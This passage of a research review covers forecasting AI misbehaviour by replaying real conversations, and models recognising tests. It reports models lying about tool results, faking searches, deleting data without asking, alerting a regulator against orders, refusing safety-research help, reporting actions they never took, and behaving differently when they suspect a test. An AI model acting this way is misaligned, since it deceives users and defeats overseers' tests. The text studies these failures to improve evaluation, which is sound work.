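Clutter may affect some agents more than others. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six web agents on generated sites, which they had to explore to find the correct item among others that only looked right. With three false items instead of one, the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI lost about 10% of their success at this part of the task, while the other four lost 26–49% of theirs. A test with tidy data could therefore overstate how often agents succeed and hide a large difference between them. The tasks with more false items may have been harder in other ways, so the exact effect of the false items is uncertain.

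*DuMateBench* (2026) is better designed to isolate the effect of clutter. Its software adds outdated results, duplicate records and irrelevant documents to a folder without changing the files the agent needs. Running every task with and without the extra files would show how much the clutter lowers the agent's success rate.

In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulated phone apps, removing unrelated records for some of the agents, and then tested them all in the full apps. The agent trained with all the records succeeded in 51.6% of attempts, and those trained with fewer succeeded in 47.3–49.7%. The differences are within the margin of error of about 6 points. Even a clear difference would show only that removing the records during training produces a worse agent. Finding out whether removing them inflates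 test scores would require testing the same trained agent with and without them.

None of these experiments compares invented records with those of a real organisation, so the size of the error from invented data is unknown. Privacy makes such a comparison hard for outside researchers, but a company could do it internally. The shop could run its refund test in a sandbox filled with invented customers, then repeat it with the same kinds of request on a copy of its own database, with payments and outgoing emails switched off. If the agent did worse with the real records, the shop could check the failures for causes such as duplicate accounts or edited orders, and add those to the invented data at the same rate as in its database.

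## Forecasts from simulated deployment checked against production

A company with a deployed model can test its next model on real past requests before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often it would misbehave, then measured how often it misbehaved with real users.

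### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. After software has removed names and account details from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, the researchers pick user messages from them at random. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message, and GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. Any earlier replies in the conversation are by GPT-5.2.

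An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. They then finalize the instructions for a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, which labels each new reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader labels replies from real GPT-5.4 conversations.

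Because the same grader scores both simulated deployment and production, a change in strictness can't explain a difference between the forecast and the production rate. Using the same grader also hides its mistakes. If it misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore tests how well the measured rate transfers, and the measured rate is the true rate only if the grader is right.

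The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 of which concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. The data include only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and exclude business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, programs that call the models directly and conversations with attached files. Rates of misbehaviour could be quite different in the excluded traffic. None of the categories measures whether the model completed its task.

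Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. Williams and colleagues publicly registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anybody on the team looked at the results. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from older data.

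### Forecasts of direction and of level

A release team first wants to know whether a problem will become more or less common. OpenAI usually predicts this with challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across three releases, the real rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

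The simulation and the challenging prompts gave different predictions in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these were about extremism, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. The simulation's lead shrinks when smaller changes are included, with the direction correct in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the prompts.

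Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the real ones, measuring each error as the larger rate divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 is off by a factor of 1.5. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

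That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare in all of them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between forecast and real rates is about 0.88, calculated from the published figures. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

Assuming that nothing will change is therefore a serious competitor. Here are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

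| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows the simulation was closer to the truth than the old rate, and in the last three it was further away. To compare the two over all categories, the researchers scored each forecast $p$ against the $K$ cases that the grader found among $N$ real replies:

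$$\text{loss}(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr].$$

The loss is lower when the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation had a slightly higher average loss than the old rates. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66). The April forecasts had at first looked better (*p* = 0.20), until the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

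Common misbehaviours dominate this score. The simulation succeeded in forecasting lies about tools but failed in forecasting fabricated facts, and these two results almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5, but this hardly affected the score because it involved fewer than five replies in 100,000. A safety team that cares most about rare and serious categories might prefer a different score.

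The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The first result makes the simulation look better than it is, because the old rate is bound to be wrong in categories chosen for their large changes, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Unlike the old rate, though, the simulation can predict a change before release, and it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

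The simulation also came closer to the real rate than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories, but those prompts are a weak baseline for rates because the researchers had to convert the share of failed prompts into a real rate with a formula fitted to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent crime, so the formula predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 11.4. The test comparing the simulation with the prompts gave *p* = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmation because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the results.

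### Unrealistic environment or outdated conversations?

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the live product. After the release, the researchers could separate the two by also replaying real GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers old GPT-5.2 conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

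$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first factor on the right changes only the conversations, so it measures the effect of outdated ones. The second factor changes only the environment and keeps the model and conversations the same, so it is a swap experiment with real users' traffic on one side. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

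The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If outdated conversations account for at most a factor of 2.5, the environment must have lowered the forecast at least eightfold.

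Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, the most harmful difference was in the code around the model, which is part of the agent under test and not one of the seven components of a test. A team can usually copy that code exactly.

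Calculator hacking also shows that a simulation can reveal a problem and still give a wrong estimate of how common it is. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of that model's simulated conversations would have found it before release. It is the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common, so it is weak evidence of how well the audit would find a rarer kind.

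The conversations mattered less, but the period they came from still made a difference. In a typical category, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product during those weeks. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from long periods and now think the most recent weeks would have been better.

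A team can also reduce the environment's effect by forecasting the change between models instead of the rate itself. If the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor, comparing the two simulated rates cancels it out. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was. For sexual content, however, the same correction made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

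OpenAI has adopted this approach in its system cards, the safety reports that it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5 and predicts that the two models will produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It also replays GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 to measure the simulated environment's error before the new model is released. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance.

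The same improvements to the simulation changed the method so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier published GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. Running the old and new versions side by side for one release would have avoided this gap in the record of forecasts checked against production.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Most of this work concerns chat, where one reply needs few tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, and many of them read or change files, servers and other systems. Nobody can rebuild all those systems as they were when the task originally ran. Letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

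Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model emulate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each task, and another copy of GPT-5.4 produced the tool responses. The emulator could draw on four resources:

- **The original run.** If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as GPT-5.4 did, it can get the same response. This also reproduces outages and other failures, which matter because they often provoke misbehaviour.
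- **The code as it was at the time.** The emulator can run commands on this copy in an isolated container and return the actual result.
- **Past tool responses.** A searchable collection from other conversations shows what each tool's responses normally look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The emulator can look up what a live service would probably have returned, without changing anything.

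With these resources, the set-up combines emulator, recording, sandbox and live service. The researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the four resources, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each resource seemed to help on its own.

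### Passing as real is not the same as behaving the same

A result of 49.5% could mean that the simulation is excellent or that the judge is poor. The judge was the same model as the emulator, and the researchers had improved the emulator's instructions against it over eight rounds, though they also improved the judge's instructions. The two endings also came from different models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but this difference apparently didn't help the judge tell them apart. Other published figures are somewhat lower. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that simulated runs won 47.5% of the time with an earlier emulator, which had access only to the code and the original run. In July, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs won 42% of the time, perhaps because that judge is better.

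Even a perfect judge would reveal little about rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one real run out of 1,000 and never in the simulation. If the judge spotted every one of those runs and guessed on the rest, simulated runs would still win 49.95% of the time, yet the forecast rate of serious misbehaviour would be zero. Conversely, a judge may recognise simulated runs by a harmless detail, such as a date format, even though the agent behaves exactly as it would in reality.

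The emulator is probably least reliable when GPT-5.5 does something GPT-5.4 didn't, because the original run is a good guide only while the two models act in roughly the same way. If GPT-5.5 deletes a folder that GPT-5.4 never touched, the emulator has to infer the consequences. Checks of other tool simulators have found that a response can be convincing even when the simulated state is wrong.

Comparing rates of behaviour tests the simulation more directly. When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the original runs ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This suggests the simulation is accurate when the tested model behaves much like the one that produced the original runs.

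The simulation predicted that a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees started using the model, OpenAI monitored its behaviour and found an increase of similar size. This is better evidence than the judge's verdicts because it concerns the behaviour itself. But some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an advantage the simulation would lack for an entirely new model. OpenAI also warns that its employees use the model differently from outside customers.

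### How much the replayed conversations resembled a test

Williams and colleagues also measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, its tendency to recognise a test, in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each complete conversation as real use or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and 98.9–100% of those from traditional tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

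The other two measures come from the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before replying. In 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 1.2–26.8% of runs in traditional alignment tests. In 0.12% of real conversations and 0.84–76% of runs in traditional tests, it engaged in metagaming, which means reasoning about how its reply would be graded or monitored. On all three measures, the results from replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real ones.

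These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own old conversations. In a real forecast, a new model reads its predecessor's earlier replies, which might be unusual input for it. The comparison also used only chat, so it did not test the emulated tools needed to simulate a coding agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from a later simulation with emulated tools. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so some of the difference between 9.6% and 0.76% may come from Astra being more inclined to think about tests in any setting. Comparing Astra's simulated runs with its own real ones would settle this. Rates of metagaming, however, were almost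 the same in simulated and real use.

OpenAI also checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour. Astra had 34 serious flags, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra had 57% fewer. So Astra's lead didn't come from the tasks where a model said it suspected a test, although a model can also recognise a test without writing it down.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

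Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users shared their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Using conversations that were two or three years old and came from a different group of users therefore made the forecasts noticeably worse, but they were still useful. They were a weak guide for choosing between models, correctly predicting which of two would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

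*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between rates on WildChat and rates in production. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared on WildChat prompts at close to its real rate, although the conversations predate that model. However, errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they contain few of the long tasks with tools in which agents go wrong.

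Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader for misaligned behaviour couldn't see the chain of thought, a difference that chance could explain. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge without seeing what the model thought it knew.

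WildChat can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. The ranking almost matched that of Petri, a set of artificial scenarios from Anthropic, for the 11 models that both covered. But both tests could still be wrong about real use. Only OpenAI's models have been compared with production data, so it is unknown whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

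### Failures too rare or too new to appear

A replay can find only failures that the sampled conversations trigger. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit, even with real GPT-5.4 conversations. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect anything that occurred at least ten times among about 700,000 replies. A behaviour with a true rate of one in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average and fewer than ten times with a probability of 0.5%. The audit found nothing new, so new misbehaviour above that rate is unlikely if the assumption holds, but the researchers tested the audit's sensitivity only on calculator hacking. The result provides little evidence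 about misbehaviour below that rate.

Replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their true share would make rare failures easier to measure, but it wouldn't cover abilities the old model lacked. If a shop's current agent can only answer questions, its records contain no customer trying to talk it into a refund. To test an agent that can pay refunds, the shop would have to write those attempts itself or wait for real customers to make them. Even when the old model had the ability, replacing one reply leaves out how customers respond to the new agent and what they learn to ask for next. Williams and colleagues saw no clear improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but those experiments used successive chat models with similar abilities.

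## Whether agents recognise a test, and which parts give it away

In ordinary hardware testing, an unrealistic part matters only if it affects the task, because hardware such as a braking system works the same way on a test track as on a road unless somebody has programmed it to tell the two apart. A language model can also react to details that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose every customer in the refund test has an email address ending in "example.com". The addresses don't make the refund harder or easier to handle, but they may lead the model to treat the case as a test and follow the shop's policy more strictly than it would with a real customer. A tester therefore can't dismiss a discrepancy just because it is too small to affect the task.

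### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean three things. A model may be *able to detect* a test, which researchers check by showing it a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. It may *mention a test unprompted*, in its reasoning or its reply. Or it may *act differently* because it thinks someone is testing it, and only this makes the test's conclusion wrong.

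*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's unprompted mentions of being tested as a lower limit on awareness, and its ability to detect a test when asked as closer to an upper limit. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while working. That study instead uses a model trained to leave a marker, which gives researchers a label for each case.

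Models can also behave differently in a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to write type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program expects) more often in test-like situations. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The difference in type hints between test-like and ordinary situations remained, at 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Searching for suspicious words can therefore miss this behaviour, but because the researchers trained it into the models, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models behave this way.

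### Separating the task from the environment

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In their scenarios, the model is meant to believe it is a research assistant inside an AI company.

The study used Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated tests, in which a second language model plays the user and makes up the tool responses. On its own, this second model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, gave obviously fake responses or behaved unlike a real user. The institute therefore built a version of Petri that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers inspected the requests that the real program sends so that they could copy its tools and the way it manages context.

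Souly and colleagues distinguish two causes of suspicion. *Task-driven awareness* comes from what the model has to do, and *environment-driven awareness* from unrealistic users, tools or responses. To separate the two, they took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulated environment.

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
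|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions | Ordinary | Real |
| Re-created sessions | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | High-stakes | Simulated |

Three Claude models then saw pairs of transcripts and had to say which was more likely to come from a test. They could hardly tell re-created sessions from real ones. Most did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all three recognised the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than the real sessions, so for these models the task was a stronger clue than the environment. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes.

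The study included no high-stakes tasks in a real environment, so it can't show whether a model would be just as suspicious of such a task in real use. Souly and colleagues point out that if it would, the test could still represent that situation fairly.

The Opus 4.5 version mentioned a possible test unprompted in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. The models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't show a settled belief. Petri can rewind a conversation and try again when the model becomes suspicious, so counting only the final attempt gives a lower rate.

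The study found no confirmed sabotage, but Souly and colleagues caution that a model might behave differently when it is confident that nobody would catch it. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 version often refused to help with safety research in the tests, and Sonnet 4.5 refused twice when staff asked for help with their actual research. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they show that the refusals weren't limited to tests, even though the models could recognise the tests when asked.

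### What a real harness and extra computation added

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make such tests more realistic in two ways. One was to run the tested model inside the program that customers use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so that it gets that program's real standing instructions, tool definitions and automatic reminders. Another model still plays the user and invents the tool responses, with no real state behind them.

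Their other method, critique refinement, uses extra computation on each simulated message or tool response. The simulator writes a draft, a copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks artificial, and the simulator revises the draft. A copy of the tested model then picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, the simulator refined four drafts in parallel, each for two rounds.

The researchers measured the effect by showing the tested model pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the simulated transcript, so guessing would give 50%.

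| Tested model | Coding tests, standard | Coding tests, real program | General tests, standard | General tests, extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 14% | 23% |

Using the real program produced statistically significant gains only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining it with four rounds of critique gave the highest rate for every model in the coding tests, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. The real program also did little to reduce unprompted mentions of a test. Critique did much more, and adding it to the real program lowered Opus 4.7's awareness score from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked, however, the model could still identify nearly all the simulated transcripts, so a tester who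 looked only at unprompted mentions might wrongly think the problem was solved.

Many of these tests involved high-stakes situations, which partly explains the low win rates. To isolate the effect of the environment, Ahlqvist and colleagues used the institute's approach to re-create 50 real Claude Code sessions. They started each simulation from the user's first message and compared the result with the original session.

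Critique raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points on all four models tested. The real program raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them but not on Opus 4.7, and combining the methods did not consistently raise it further. With the best single method, the win rate was still below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so these models picked the real session more than four times out of five even when the task was the same. The institute's older models had performed close to chance in a similar comparison. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but the two studies also used different simulators and asked different questions.

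Extra computation cost more money and also made the simulator drift away from the situation it was supposed to test. GPT-5.5's tests fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely they followed their instructions. The other models' tests drifted less, and the gains in realism remained when the researchers looked only at tests that had stayed close to their instructions.

The researchers also found more misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less in GPT-5.5, when they made the tests more realistic. These changes don't measure how much evaluation awareness had distorted the original tests, because the new versions differed in other ways too. In one standard test, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station, found falsified figures and alerted the regulator against orders. In the more realistic version, no permit limit was exceeded, the manager was reachable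 and nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to stand down, so it had much less reason to act on its own. The more realistic tests were also longer, which gave Opus 4.8 more chances to report actions it hadn't taken.

When a similar amount of computation was spent on longer tests, with 235 turns instead of 30 spread over several attempts, the simulator found attempts with more misbehaviour than critique refinement did. But the attempts chosen for their realism reached a win rate of only 18% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement. Longer tests are therefore better for finding out whether a failure exists, while refinement is better if a team is worried that the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

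### Format, context and the writer's style

A benchmark that measures how well models recognise tests can also show which cues they use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

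The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, each company's newest model scored highest in its family. But the models may have told tests from real use partly by recognising the kind of task. About three-quarters of the test transcripts were chats, compared with little more than half of the real ones, and the rest were mostly coding sessions. Labelling every chat a test and every coding session real would give an AUROC of about 0.60.

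The wording of the question also affects the answer. When asked about the purpose of transcripts from some benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that it was to get a real task done. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it called them tests more than 89% of the time. A task can evidently look useful even when the transcript looks like a benchmark. The researchers chose the best questions for each model separately because a fixed set lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

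The style of the model that wrote a transcript is another cue. In an experiment where six models judged one another's real sessions, which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it looked. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most realistic. This complicates the institute's comparison, in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions but each judge wrote its own simulated ones. The writer's style also affects replayed conversations, such as those in OpenAI's comparison with production. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of a conversation with the judge's own, the original writer still explained 8–11% of the variation.

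All these results depend on asking the model. A question that mentions tests can itself make the model suspicious, and the AUROC corrects for this only if suspicion rises equally for test and real transcripts. The researchers also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested for this kind of question.

The cues that models use to recognise a test probably change as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned either format, such as multiple-choice options, or obviously invented details. Near 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the request.

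An analysis that traced two of the models' answers back to individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with these explanations. In the smaller model, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal that pointed to a test, compared with about 45% in the larger one. Cleaning up the format may therefore help less with larger models. But even the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

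Some evidence suggests that context matters more in agent tests too. In a survey of open models on misbehaviour scenarios, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Instructions to reflect on their own thinking also contributed to the models' awareness, and removing those instructions eliminated it even in capable models.

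### Suspicion in robot tasks

In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) put six models in charge of an imagined or simulated robot and gave them harmless-sounding requests with a hidden danger. In one, a colleague asks the robot to prepare a buffer solution, but the two bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine when mixed. The same 11 tasks appear in six settings. In the four single-turn settings, the model gives one answer to a description or picture. In the two closed-loop settings, it issues one command at a time and sees the result.

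Models acted unsafely in 14% of episodes when they gave advice about an imagined robot in a chat, but in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models, so a chat-based safety test would have badly understated how often they acted unsafely when controlling the arm.

In episodes with a hazard where Alt could read the reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Models rarely mentioned that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. Early versions of the tasks presented the hazard immediately, which made models suspicious, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs before it.

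The harmless control versions of the tasks help show which cues gave the test away. When advising about an imagined robot, DeepSeek suspected a test in 80% of harmless episodes and 61% of hazardous ones, so the hazard was not the main cue. In the simulator, it suspected a test in 14% of harmless episodes and 29% of hazardous ones. The danger in the task apparently became a more important cue once the setting looked less like an exam question.

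DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of those where it didn't. Alt suggests that, if this pattern holds more widely, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

The setting affected both suspicion and safety, so the association doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer. DeepSeek was most suspicious in the imagined-robot chat, where it acted unsafely in only 2% of episodes. It was much less suspicious in the simulator, where it acted unsafely in 80%. Even if suspicion had no effect within any setting, Alt's figures imply unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without, so the mix of settings explains about 9 of the 15 points. The rest could come from suspicion, or from differences between the tasks in which the model became suspicious and those in which it didn't.

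Suspecting a test can also push a model towards the unsafe action. In one episode involving bleach and acid, DeepSeek recognised that it was in a simulated test, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the pour.

### Experiments that change the belief

To find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the suspicion and keep the task the same. The simplest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. With the note, models mentioned a test more often and their bias fell greatly. But models may also have read the note as a request to be careful, and being told about a test may not affect a model in the same way as noticing a clue itself, such as an odd email address.

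Researchers can also edit the reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed sentences about a test in the reasoning of open-weight models, then let the models continue from there. They found that stated awareness had little causal effect on behaviour. Sentences at the very start had more effect than later ones, perhaps because the models had settled on an answer before they mentioned a test. In contrast, Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. The first study covered more models and benchmarks, but an average over many models can hide a strong effect in one of them.

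A third method changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem located a pattern linked to test awareness and strengthened or weakened it. Weakening it in Qwen3 raised the rate at which the model carried out harmful tasks from 20% to 42%. Strengthening it in QwQ raised the rate from 36% to 56%. Test awareness may make a model behave better because it acts as if it is being graded, or worse because it acts as if nothing real is at stake.

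The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing patterns linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. This fits the idea that the model had behaved better because it suspected a test. But a model that is less alert to suspicious content may also be worse at noticing a harmful request, whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

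A model's behaviour also depends on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates suspecting a test of abilities from suspecting a test of limits. On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought someone was testing its abilities than when it thought someone was testing its limits. Counting both as "awareness" could make two large effects cancel out. Together, these experiments show that a belief about testing can change behaviour, but the size and direction of the change vary too much to be used to correct a test score.

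### More realism or other evidence

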